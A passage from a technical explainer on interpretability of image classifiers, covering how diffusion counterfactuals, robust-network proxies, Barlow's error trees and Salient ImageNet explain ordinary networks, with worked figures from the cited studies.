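As the step number t rises, ᾱ falls towards zero, so x changes from a photograph into pure noise. Running the process backwards from pure noise generates a new picture. DVCE uses 200 steps but starts at step 100 with a noisy version of the original photograph, in which the noise hides the details but not the rough layout. The diffusion model then fills in new details, and a classifier influences which ones appear.

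At each step the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner picture, μ_θ, and the amount of random variation around it, Σ_θ. DVCE shifts the proposal before drawing the next picture:

$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\|\mu_\theta\|_2\left(C_c\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}-C_d\frac{d}{\|d\|_2}\right)$$

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the probability of the new label. The diffusion model was trained without labels, so only g can move the picture towards the new class. The gradient d points away from the original photograph, so subtracting it keeps the picture close. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so the same weights (C_c = 0.1 and C_d = 0.15) work for all pictures and classifiers. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so the method estimates the finished picture and gives the classifier that estimate.

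When g came from an ordinary network alone, the results resembled adversarial examples. Augustin and colleagues tried to change an image of a ladybug into one of a weevil for a Swin Transformer, an ordinary classifier. The classifier was 99% confident that the result showed a weevil, but the image had hardly changed.

Their remedy is the *cone projection*. Let v be the ordinary network's gradient and w the gradient of a robust ResNet-50 for the same label. The cone contains every direction within an angle α of v. If w lies inside the cone, the method uses w. Otherwise it uses a direction on the cone's edge, as near to w as possible:

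$$g=\begin{cases} w & \text{if } \angle(w,v)\le\alpha\\ \langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{if } \angle(w,v)>\alpha\end{cases}\qquad u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}$$

Here w⊥ is w minus its component along v. Augustin and colleagues set α to 30°, so u has a component of length 0.87 along the ordinary gradient and one of length 0.5 along w⊥, which only the robust network supplies.

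A small step along u raises the ordinary network's log-probability for the new label at 87% of the fastest possible rate, so the network's confidence in that label should rise whatever the robust component adds to the image. This fails if the two gradients are more than 120° apart, because ⟨u,w⟩ is then negative.

### How much of the picture comes from the robust network

The 30° limit is hard to judge by intuition, because two random directions in a space of 196,608 dimensions are almost always within a degree of a right angle. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) recorded the gradients of both classifiers while DVCE processed 100 pictures. About 97.73% of the pairs were more than 60° apart, so nearly every step used the edge of the cone.

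When w is almost perpendicular to v, w⊥ is almost the same as w, so the robust gradient enters each step nearly intact at half strength. The ordinary network's larger component looks mostly like static. It can raise that network's confidence without changing what a person sees, while the robust component adds shapes that belong to the class. Most of the visible change could then come from the robust network, even though the ordinary one contributes more to each step.

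The original paper's test of the angle fits this account. With a ConvNeXt, another ordinary classifier, angles of 15° or less often gave pictures without features of the new class, and these features appeared in every picture only at 30° or more. Farid and colleagues also printed pictures made with both networks next to pictures made with the robust one alone. Adding the ordinary network made little difference, and they concluded that the changes couldn't be attributed solely to it. But they showed only a few examples, and the angles don't measure what a viewer sees.

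Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They ran DVCE with and without the cone projection. For each classifier, they took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes and steered each photograph towards a similar class, such as from cheetah to leopard. They used other classifiers to check whether the result belonged to the new class, as a cheap substitute for human judges. One of the classifiers they explained was an untrained network with random weights.

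| Share of pictures given the new label by | ConvNeXt, with robust helper | ConvNeXt, without | Untrained network, with robust helper | Untrained network, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier under explanation | 95% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| AlexNet | 36% | 6% | 23% | 4% |
| UNet encoder | 40% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| Swin Transformer | 54% | 20% | 14% | 0% |

The untrained network's gradient contains no information about leopards, yet other classifiers gave the new label to 14–23% of the pictures made to explain that network. Without the robust helper, the share fell to 0–4%, so the leopard features came from the helper. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any picture that the network being explained doesn't give the new label. That would have removed all the untrained network's pictures, but it gives much less protection with a trained network, because a trained network's confidence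 rises easily.

In the ConvNeXt columns, ConvNeXt gave the new label to 83% of the pictures made without the helper, while AlexNet did so for only 6%. ConvNeXt thus accepted most pictures in which other classifiers detected no sign of the new class. When it accepts 95% of the pictures made with the helper, the visible leopard spots may have caused the new label, or invisible changes may have. High confidence shows that the picture as a whole gets the new label, but not that the visible change is responsible. One could test this by drawing the same spots on the original photograph with a method that doesn't use the ordinary network, then checking whether the network's answer changes.

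Most of the numbers that Augustin and colleagues report don't concern ordinary classifiers. In their user study, 20 people judged that 62.0% of DVCE's pictures had meaningful features of the new class, against 48.4% and 38.7% for two rival methods. But the classifier in that study was the robust ResNet-50 itself, which needs no cone projection. For ordinary classifiers, they mainly offer example pictures.

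Some of those examples do suggest that the ordinary network influences the pictures. When they steered pictures towards "Granny Smith", a green apple, the robust network's counterfactuals contained text. Those made for ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer with the robust helper did not, though the helper was presumably steering towards text. In another test they replaced the helper with each of two other robust networks, and the pictures changed only about as much as between random seeds. This is weaker evidence, because all three robust networks were trained similarly and could add the same features.

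DVCE is still useful for finding possible spurious features. Pictures steered towards "bee" gained flowers instead of a bee, and those steered towards "tiger cat" gained a tiger's face. Augustin and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found bees dwarfed by flowers, and tigers labelled as tiger cats. This check supports the claim about the data but doesn't test whether each ordinary network relies on flowers.

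### Why robust gradients trace shapes

The helper can draw leopard spots because its gradients are perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju explain this property in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* using *off-manifold robustness*. In the space of all possible pictures, natural photographs occupy a thin, curved region called the data manifold. Some small changes, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, produce another picture on the manifold, while adding static moves the picture off it.

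For a network output f and small random noise n, they compare the effect of the off-manifold part of the noise with the effect of all of it:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+n_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+n)-f(x))^2\right]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2}$$

The approximation holds because a tiny change to a picture alters the output by the dot product of the gradient and the change. A network is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the manifold. If the gradient has a component of length 3 along the manifold and one of length 4 off it, ρ is 16/25, or 64%, and a plot of the gradient looks mostly like static. When training shrinks the off-manifold component to 1, ρ falls to 1/10 and the plot mostly shows changes that occur between real photographs.

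Robust training doesn't single out off-manifold directions, so the theory must explain why it would remove sensitivity to them first. One possible reason comes from training with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Sensitivity along the manifold helps the network distinguish classes, so reducing it lowers accuracy, but sensitivity off the manifold doesn't help classify the training photographs, so the penalty removes it without lowering accuracy on them. Srinivas and colleagues admit that this doesn't rigorously explain why robust training has this effect, and they rely on experiments for the rest of the argument.

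They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and to many degrees of robustness. To estimate the manifold around each image, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive off the manifold, while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold and accuracy fell too. They found that alignment peaks at moderate robustness by comparing the gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction that makes an image more typical of its class.

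This account seems to conflict with the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which tiny patterns helped networks classify normal photographs. Because these patterns occur in natural photographs, they should lie on the manifold, yet robust training discards them. The account and the experiments may be compatible if the autoencoder loses fine detail when it compresses a picture, so that faint but predictive patterns count as off-manifold. An ordinary network's static-like gradient would then contain some information about real photographs as well as useless sensitivity, and a robust helper would hide both.

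If a robust gradient resembles the direction towards a more typical leopard, it describes how leopards look in photographs. An ordinary network may or may not use those features. The same limitation applies to DiffROAR, a test of whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that matter. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli rank each picture's pixels by gradient size, blank out all but the top k percent, and train a new network on the result. They then do the same with the bottom k percent. The DiffROAR score is the first new network's accuracy minus the second's, so a positive score means that large gradients mark the more informative pixels.

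Robust networks did considerably better than ordinary ones. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, simple fully connected networks that were robust scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary ones with k at 10%, and had positive scores at every k below 100%. Robust ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes also marked informative pixels, unlike ordinary ones. Training with a larger ε increased the scores on all four datasets.

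The new networks are trained on the pictures, without using the network that supplied the gradients. A high score therefore shows that a robust network's gradient finds pixels that predict the label, which is again a claim about the data. The low scores of ordinary networks show that their raw gradients are poor guides to informative pixels, which is a good reason to look for another tool. They don't show that ordinary networks make no use of those pixels. A network's output can depend on the whole shape of a digit and still be most sensitive to tiny changes in the background.

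### A robust network as a measure of distance

A newer method keeps the robust network out of the choice of class features and uses it only to measure distance. Zaher and colleagues work with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z, its latent code, into a picture G(z). They encode the original photograph as z₀ and a real picture of the new class as z_T, and place a chain of intermediate codes between them. The chain has an energy, which depends on how much a robust ResNet-50's activations h_k change from one picture to the next, over several layers k:

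$$E=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k}\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\left\|h_k(G(z_{i+1}))-h_k(G(z_i))\right\|_2^2$$

The weights w_k stop large layers from dominating, and δt is 1/T. The chain with the lowest energy is a *geodesic*, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space. The method uses 200 steps to find a geodesic between the original image, for example a photograph of a cat, and an unrelated image of a dog. For the next 300 steps, the dog end of the chain can move too, with a loss that keeps the ordinary classifier's answer at "dog". At intervals, the method cuts the chain back to the point nearest the original that the classifier already classifies as a dog.

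Zaher and colleagues argue that the robust distance assigns high energy to adversarial changes. The formula suggests otherwise for changes that fool only the ordinary classifier, because they hardly move a robust network's activations and so add little energy. The protection seems more likely to come from starting at a real image of a dog and stopping after a limited number of steps. The robust distance still helps with a different problem. Visibly different pictures can have nearly the same activations in an ordinary network, so a path measured with those activations can jump between them with almost no energy.

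Zaher and colleagues tested the method on ordinary VGG-19 classifiers. On AFHQ, a collection of animal faces, 95% of its pictures received the new label, compared with 92% to 98% for four rival methods, though they call many of the rivals' pictures adversarial. As with DVCE, we can learn little from this success rate. The new method also did better on the quality measures, but the margin depended on which network measured the distance to the original photograph. With a separate robust network, the new method scored 0.31 and the best rival 1.75 (lower is better). With an ordinary VGG-16 that was not used in the search, the scores were 0.53 and 0.65. The larger gap under the robust network is to be expected, because the new method also uses a robust network's measure of distance to make its pictures.

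### Readable pictures without a robust network

Farid and colleagues replaced the robust classifier with a filter. Their diffusion model can estimate the noise in a picture with or without the class as an input, and the difference between the two estimates points towards that class. At each location, the filter compares this direction with the ordinary classifier's gradient. It keeps the gradient if the angle between them is below a threshold of about 45° to 55° and sets it to zero otherwise. The filter can remove parts of the classifier's gradient but, unlike the cone projection, it doesn't add another classifier's gradient.

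An ordinary ResNet-50 gave the new label to 98.4% of the pictures made for it without the filter and 83% to 84% of those made with it, about the same as for DVCE. The filtered pictures were more realistic by the usual automated measure when the diffusion model had also been trained on ImageNet. Some of the successes lost with the filter were probably adversarial. Others may have depended on patterns that the classifier really uses but that the filter would remove because the diffusion model doesn't associate them with the class.

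They then tested the weaknesses that the counterfactuals suggested. One counterfactual gave a misclassified young bald eagle the white head that the species grows only as an adult, and others suggested that the network would probably misclassify painted wooden spoons and closed-toe sandals. The researchers collected 50 photographs of each kind from the internet, and the ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. It gets about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet test photographs wrong, so at least the first two are real weak spots. The photographs are better evidence than the counterfactuals because no generator was involved in making them. They confirm where the network fails, but they don't show that the missing white head causes the eagle errors.

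In *DiG-IN* (2023), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make both counterfactuals and images that show what activates a single unit. For each unit, they first generate eight images of each of many objects from simple text prompts and find the object that activates the unit most. Starting from that prompt's encoding, they then adjust the generator's inputs to raise the activation further. The search uses the target model's own unit, so it doesn't need a matching unit in a robust network. The method shows only one concept per unit, so a unit that responds to both collars and leashes might appear to respond only to collars.

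MACO, from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), doesn't need a generator at all. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. MACO holds the magnitudes r at values typical of natural photographs and changes only the phases φ to raise a chosen score S:

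$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\; S\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves into a picture. Natural photographs contain little fine ripple, so the search can't succeed by adding a lot of it, as an unconstrained search on an ordinary network does. MACO produces readable pictures for large modern networks, where older techniques had struggled. The constraint is mild, though, because a picture with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy texture. Any recognisable object therefore has to come mostly from the network under study.

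These methods remove the main practical reason for using a robust proxy, which is that feature attacks on ordinary networks are unreadable. But Engstrom and colleagues' objection to natural-looking visualizations applies to them in different degrees. Stable Diffusion has learned what collars look like from a vast number of pictures, so it may draw a complete collar when the unit responds only to a metal ring. MACO adds much less detail of its own. Both also hide non-robust patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues warned such methods would.

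## Barlow: explaining an ordinary ResNet-50's errors with a robust model's features

In a counterfactual search, the robust helper can draw features that the ordinary network doesn't use. *Barlow*, the method behind the dog-collar result, relies less on the robust network. It uses that network to measure real photographs, and the ordinary network's mistakes on those photographs determine which measurements matter.

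Singla and colleagues named the method after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow. They modelled it on fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to find which combinations of conditions lead to a breakdown. They wanted rules such as "errors on traffic lights are 20% more common in rain and low light", without paying people to record the weather in every photograph. Barlow can analyse any classifier's errors, whereas *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) fits a simpler final layer to a network's own representation and so explains only that network.

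### From photographs to a rule

Singla and colleagues run each photograph through a ResNet-50 that they describe as adversarially trained against perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε = 3, and record the 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer. The target, an ordinary ResNet-50, classifies the same photographs. Each photograph gets a failure marker E, which is 1 if the target's prediction differs from the ImageNet label and 0 otherwise. They use ImageNet's training photographs, about 1,300 per class, because the validation set has only 50 per class.

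They then analyse one class at a time, grouping the photographs in two ways. For "goldfish", *label grouping* takes all the photographs ImageNet labels as goldfish, so the errors are goldfish the target misclassified. *Prediction grouping* takes all the photographs the target classifies as goldfish, so the errors are other things it misclassified as goldfish.

Within a group, they look for the units that tell them most about the target's failures. They measure this with *mutual information*:

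$$I(F;E)=H(E)-H(E\mid F)$$

H(E), the entropy of the failure marker, measures the uncertainty about whether the target fails on a photograph from the group. H(E | F) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation F of one unit. Singla and colleagues keep the 20 units with the highest mutual information.

A decision tree then sorts the photographs by whether a unit's activation is below a threshold. Training picks the unit and threshold that best separate failures from successes. Singla and colleagues allow at most three of these tests in a row, because people can keep only a few conditions in mind. Each end point of the tree is a *leaf*, and the tests leading to it form the rule. To put the rule into words, someone looks at the six photographs that activate the unit most, along with their heatmaps and feature attacks.

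### Error rate, error coverage and ALER

For a leaf containing the photographs C, within a group S, Singla and colleagues define:

$$\mathrm{ER}(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{photographs in }C}\qquad \mathrm{EC}(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{errors in }S}\qquad \mathrm{BER}=\mathrm{ER}(S)$$

ER is the leaf's error rate, EC is its error coverage, and BER is the base error rate of the whole group. A useful rule needs both a high error rate and high coverage. A leaf with three photographs, all misclassified, has an error rate of 100% but accounts for almost none of the group's errors. A leaf containing the whole group covers every error but doesn't narrow down where they occur.

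To score a whole tree T, they combine the two in the average leaf error rate, or ALER:

$$\mathrm{ALER}(T)=\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{leaves}(T)}\mathrm{ER}(C_l)\times\mathrm{EC}(C_l)$$

This is an average of the leaves' error rates, weighted by their coverages. The coverages add up to 1, so at least one leaf must have an error rate at least as high as the ALER. Singla and colleagues report ALER − BER, the improvement over having no tree. They also use the product ER × EC to identify a tree's most important leaf.

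The Barlow paper doesn't score its tree with the usual classifier metrics, such as precision and recall, because those depend on the tree predicting individual failures. If every leaf has an error rate below 50%, the best guess for any photograph is that the target model classifies it correctly. The tree then predicts no failures and scores zero, even if one leaf has four times the error rate of another.

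### Purses without buckles

The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 30.85% of the photographs that ImageNet labels "purse". Limited to one split, the tree divides these photographs by whether the activation of unit 1456 is below 0.3641. The heatmaps and feature attacks for this unit suggest that it responds to buckles. The error rate is 41.79% among photographs below the threshold, which account for 64.09% of all the purse errors.

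Those figures are enough to work out the rest of the tree. The share of purse photographs in the low-buckle leaf is

$$p=\frac{\mathrm{EC}\times\mathrm{BER}}{\mathrm{ER}}=\frac{0.6409\times0.3085}{0.4179}\approx0.473$$

The other leaf has the remaining 52.7% of the photographs and 35.91% of the errors, which gives it an error rate of

$$\frac{0.3591\times0.3085}{0.5269}\approx0.210$$

For a class of 1,300 photographs, the counts would be roughly these:

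| | Buckle unit below 0.3641 | Buckle unit at or above 0.3641 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 615 | 685 | 1,300 |
| Errors | 257 | 144 | 401 |
| Error rate | 41.8% | 21.0% | 30.9% |
| Share of all errors | 64.1% | 35.9% | 100% |

The ALER is then 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.2103 × 0.3591 = 0.2678 + 0.0755 = 0.3433, the value Singla and colleagues report. It exceeds the base error rate by 0.0348.

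That difference has a simple meaning. A leaf's coverage equals its share of the photographs times its error rate, divided by the base error rate. Putting this into the formula for ALER gives

$$\mathrm{ALER}-\mathrm{BER}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ER})}{\mathrm{BER}}$$

where the variance is taken over photographs, each counted with the error rate of its leaf. The score is therefore zero if the target fails equally often in every leaf, and it grows as the errors become more uneven.

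The purse errors are only mildly uneven across the threshold. Knowing which side a photograph falls on removes about 4% of the uncertainty about whether the network gets it wrong (0.037 of 0.891 bits). But the error rates in the two leaves differ by about 21 percentage points, roughly eight times the standard error of the difference, which is too large to be a chance result of searching 2,048 units.

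In other classes, a single unit separates the errors much more clearly. For photographs labelled "baseball", the best unit responds to the stitching on the ball. The ordinary network is wrong on 30.3% of the photographs where this unit's activation is below its threshold, and on about 0.5% of the rest, by the same calculation. A unit from the robust network can therefore identify photographs that the ordinary network, which has different weights, almost always classifies correctly.

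### What the buckle rule leaves open

Singla and colleagues show randomly chosen errors from the low-buckle leaf, and none has a visible buckle. This supports their interpretation of the unit but does little to explain the errors, because the network correctly classified 58% of the photographs in that leaf, and most of those presumably lack a visible buckle too.

As with the dog collars, the tree could give the same result even if the network ignored buckles, because buckles may be visible mainly in close-ups, where any purse is easier to recognise.

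Singla and colleagues call the buckle "correlated, not causal", in line with their caveat that a proxy's features are attributes of the data. Elsewhere they go further and sort their findings into *spurious correlations*, such as food on a plate, and *overemphasized features*, which belong to the object but get too much weight from the model. They put the buckle in the second category and suggest masking buckles in the training photographs. That advice only makes sense if the ordinary network relies on buckles, which the tree can't establish.

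The Barlow paper leaves causal tests to later work, and suggests using counterfactuals that change the model as well as the pictures. It also calls for an accuracy measure that credits a model only when it is right for the right reasons, because removing a model's access to a spurious but predictive feature often lowers its ordinary accuracy.

### The same units applied to two targets

Singla and colleagues also used Barlow to explain a robust ResNet-50. To compare the two models, they took the most important leaf of each tree and called it valid if it covered more than 20% of the errors and its error rate was more than ten percentage points above the base rate. The purse leaf passes narrowly, with a rise of 10.94 points. One of the five examples at the front of the paper, the rule for "maillot" (a swimsuit class), would fail because errors rise by only 9.72 points when the water unit is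 highly active.

| Questions allowed | Grouping | Classes with a valid leaf, ordinary target | Classes with a valid leaf, robust target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label | 59.6% | 97.7% |
| 1 | Prediction | 21.1% | 78.7% |
| 3 | Label | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 3 | Prediction | 64.9% | 80.4% |

With one question, the results are much better for the robust target. Singla and colleagues call this intuitive, since the features come from a robust model. The robust network's predictions depend only on its own penultimate units, but those units don't necessarily contain the information that determines the ordinary network's predictions.

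The comparison also favours the model that makes more errors. The test requires a fixed rise of ten points, which is easier to reach from a higher starting point. Dividing by the base rate gives the relative increase a leaf needs:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ER}(C)}{\mathrm{BER}}>1+\frac{0.1}{\mathrm{BER}}$$

The ordinary network's "forklift" predictions are wrong 10.5% of the time, so a valid leaf must have nearly twice that base error rate. For the robust network's "impala" predictions, which are wrong 35.4% of the time, a leaf needs only about 1.3 times the base rate.

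Singla and colleagues also plotted ALER − BER, and they report that the robust target scores higher even when the base error rates are similar. This solves only part of the problem, because the robust network makes more errors overall. A class with a 40% error rate is among the hardest for the ordinary network but closer to average for the robust one, so matching the error rates means comparing different kinds of class.

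With three questions and label grouping, the gap in valid leaves almost disappears, with both targets near 90%. The robust target still has the higher ALER − BER. Its share of valid leaves falls from 97.7% to 89.9%, probably because a tree with three questions can have eight leaves, and when the errors are spread over that many, the top leaf more often covers less than a fifth of them. Deeper trees can also fit chance patterns more easily, and the procedure uses the same photographs to choose the units, set the thresholds and measure the leaves. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that the robust units describe both networks equally well.

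The two targets also fail on different photographs. For the same class, the tree often picks a different unit:

| Class (label grouping) | Target | What the unit seems to show | Base error | Error where the unit is low | Share of errors there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | Ordinary | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Purse | Robust | Strings | 72.8% | 92.6% | 50.1% |
| Tiger cat | Ordinary | Close-up face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
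| Tiger cat | Robust | Green background | 77.2% | 87.9% | 95.2% |

Both trees chose from robust features, so their different choices come from the targets' errors. This supports Barlow's design, since the method responds to the model it is supposed to explain. Running the analysis on the robust network alone would be misleading, because it would suggest that tiger cats need a green background, when a different unit best separates the ordinary network's errors.

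Some of the tiger-cat errors may be mistakes in ImageNet's labels. Barlow counts any answer that differs from the label as a failure, and Augustin and colleagues found tigers among the training photographs labelled "tiger cat". If the ordinary network classifies those photographs as tigers, the tree will pick out a group with a high error rate even though the network's answers are correct.

### How well people can read the units

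A rule about unit 1456 is useful only if someone can say what the unit detects. Singla and colleagues tested whether people could do this with 1,200 visualizations, from ten units for each of 60 classes under both groupings. They chose the classes on which the robust network's error rate was highest, lowest and in the middle. Each visualization showed the photographs that most activated a unit, their heatmaps and the feature attacks. Nearly every visualization went to five crowd workers, and 312 workers gave 5,971 answers in total.

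More than 800 of the 1,200 visualizations had average ratings above 3 for both ease of understanding and confidence. When asked which view helped most, workers chose heatmaps in 43% of answers, feature attacks in 18%, and both in 32%. Half of the answers therefore gave at least some credit to feature attacks, the view that requires a robust network.

These ratings measure how well workers felt they understood the units, and some workers who felt sure disagreed with each other. For one unit that the paper lists as easy to describe, which came from photographs the network called "scuba diver", workers' descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". Singla and colleagues measured agreement by using a language tool to turn each description into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The short descriptions of this unit had an average similarity of 0. Agreement was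 higher when the photographs contained few objects and those objects stood out.

The crowd study did not include an ordinary network for comparison. In an appendix, Singla and colleagues took the five classes on which the ordinary network made the most errors, including water jug, horned viper and tape player. For each class, they found the unit in each network most closely tied to those errors. They judged the robust network's pictures to be much easier to interpret, based on their own impression of ten visualizations. They said they had not run a quantitative comparison with human subjects and encouraged others to do so.

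*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) later reported a test that addresses much of this question. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to say which was which. They could consult reference images for the unit, either real photographs or synthetic feature visualizations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine networks, with 30 people per unit.

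With synthetic images, people did significantly better on a robust ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, which supports the impression in the Barlow appendix. But real photographs helped far more than synthetic images for every network, including the robust one. With photographs, people got about 80% right and the differences between networks were mostly not significant, so the robust network's advantage is largest for synthetic images, the less useful kind. However, the test used a standard form of feature visualization and units from many layers, so it doesn't measure how much a feature attack adds to photographs and heatmaps of a penultimate-layer unit.

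A second result from the same experiment bears more directly on Barlow's rules. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned pictures, by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, so people understood much less about what a unit did just below its peak activation than at the peak.

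Barlow's thresholds are usually far below a unit's peak activation. The buckle threshold splits the purse photographs almost in half, but the name "buckle" comes from the six photographs that activate the unit most. A photograph just above the threshold may contain a buckle, a metal clasp, or only a patch of leather with a similar edge. Before trusting the rule, a reader would want to see photographs from both sides of the threshold.

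### A trial with practitioners

Singla and colleagues also ran one-hour sessions with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, all experienced in vision tasks. Each looked at two groups of photographs with decision trees of two questions. The first group was one of five whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. Every participant could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe both. The others struggled with units that seemed to combine two things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how a unit's appearance changed with its activation. The second difficulty is what one would expect from Zimmermann and colleagues' harder task.

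The participants found the tool useful and suggested ways to fix the errors, most often by collecting more data. One participant suspected that a unit for seat belts was really detecting hair. Another wanted to check whether most of the tiger-cat photographs had green backgrounds and, if so, to add photographs with more varied backgrounds.

However, the model they were debugging was the robust ResNet-50, which the instructions asked them to imagine their team was about to deploy. Both the features they saw and the errors came from a robust model, so the sessions tested Barlow where no proxy is needed. The tiger-cat suggestion shows why this matters. The leading feature for the robust network's errors was the green background, but for the ordinary network's errors it was a close-up face. No one carried out the suggested fixes to see whether the errors went down, which would have been a rough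 causal test for either model.

### Failures that Barlow misses

Singla and colleagues don't report how well the ordinary network's own units would separate its errors. Trees built on those units would be the obvious baseline. If their ALER were much higher than that of the trees built on the robust model's features, the difference would be an estimate of what the proxy leaves out.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to that comparison. It defines a *blindspot* as a set of pictures that people can describe in words and on which a classifier does much worse than on other pictures. The researchers created blindspots in a model so that they would know them in advance. They drew pictures of coloured shapes and trained a ResNet-18 to detect whether a picture contained a square. They gave wrong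 training labels to every picture that fitted a certain description, such as a speckled background with a striped square and some text, so that the network learned to misclassify those pictures.

They then ran Barlow and three other methods on 100 such set-ups, each with one to three blindspots. A method counted as finding a blindspot if it returned groups in which at least 80% of the pictures came from that blindspot, and if those groups together covered at least 80% of it. They repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with the threshold lowered to 50%.

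| Method | Whose representation it uses | Blindspots found, drawn shapes | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A robust network's | 43% | 9% |
| Domino | CLIP's (a network trained on captioned pictures) | 64% | 38% |
| Spotlight | The target's own | 79% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | The target's own | 88% | 48% |

Barlow did worst in both tests. It missed most of the real blindspots, but the groups it did return were usually right. In the test with shapes, only 3% of them failed to match a real blindspot, leaving out set-ups where it found none.

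The robust representation may be partly to blame. Plumb and colleagues found that the properties defining a blindspot affected the success of Barlow and Domino more than that of the two methods that used the target's own representation. One would expect this if an outside network encodes some properties less clearly than the target does. But the experiment also favored the methods that used the target's representation. The target had learned to give the opposite answer for blindspot pictures, so its penultimate layer had to separate them from the rest. That layer may not separate errors as clearly when they arise naturally, for example because a purse is too far away.

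The trees are another likely cause, and the one that Plumb and colleagues stress. Each question in a tree tests a single unit, so a pattern spread over several units is hard to isolate. Many of Barlow's failures came from groups that mixed blindspot pictures with too many others. Deeper trees did better on the set-ups used for tuning, where trees three questions deep found 7% of the blindspots and trees eleven deep found 48%, so the researchers used eleven in the main test. A rule built from three questions has at most three conditions, and these blindspots had five to seven, so the test put short rules at a disadvantage. Still, limiting depth to keep Barlow's rules readable also restricts what they can describe.

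The methods use different representations and group pictures differently, so we can't tell from these results how much of Barlow's poor performance comes from using a robust proxy. Running Barlow's trees on the target's own units would separate the two causes.

Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Salient ImageNet* that if a network gets a class right because of the class's usual background, the tree has no errors to explain. Even a perfect representation would leave this gap.

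## Salient ImageNet and the test on 89 models

Singla and Feizi wanted to find the features behind correct answers as well as errors, so they did not use the target model's errors in their search. To build their dataset, Salient ImageNet, they picked the units that contribute most to a robust network's class scores and asked people whether each unit shows part of the object. They then added noise to the image regions those units respond to and measured how much accuracy ordinary networks lost. Barlow does not include this kind of intervention on the target model.

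### Choosing units by the robust network's own scores

The robust network is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with ε = 3. To find out which units matter for class i, Singla and Feizi take the training photographs that this network labels as class i and average each unit's activation over them. They multiply the average for unit j by the weight w that connects the unit to the score for class i:

$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\; w_{i,j}$$

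A unit's neural feature importance is its average activation multiplied by its weight. A unit with an average activation of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 has an importance of 0.4, so it adds 0.4 to the score on average across the photographs. Because the score is a weighted sum, the importances of all 2,048 units add up to the average score, apart from a constant.

A unit that raises all 1,000 class scores equally doesn't affect the prediction, yet the formula could rank it near the top. The formula also uses only the robust network's weights, activations and predictions, so it measures a unit's importance to that proxy.

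Singla and Feizi started with 232 classes because annotating every class would have been expensive. They chose the classes on which an ordinary or a robust ResNet-50 was most or least accurate, and took the five most important units for each class, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs.

### Sorting the units into core and spurious

Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, with heatmaps and feature attacks, next to a definition of the class and three typical pictures. They then said whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as core for that class if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise.

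The workers judged 1,000 units core and 160 spurious, and the spurious ones belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. The workers found more spurious units in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so a longer list would probably have contained more of them.

These labels depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a pilot study, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final definition asks only whether the attribute is part of the object. A "core" label therefore means that a person would count the attribute as part of the object, not that a network needs it.

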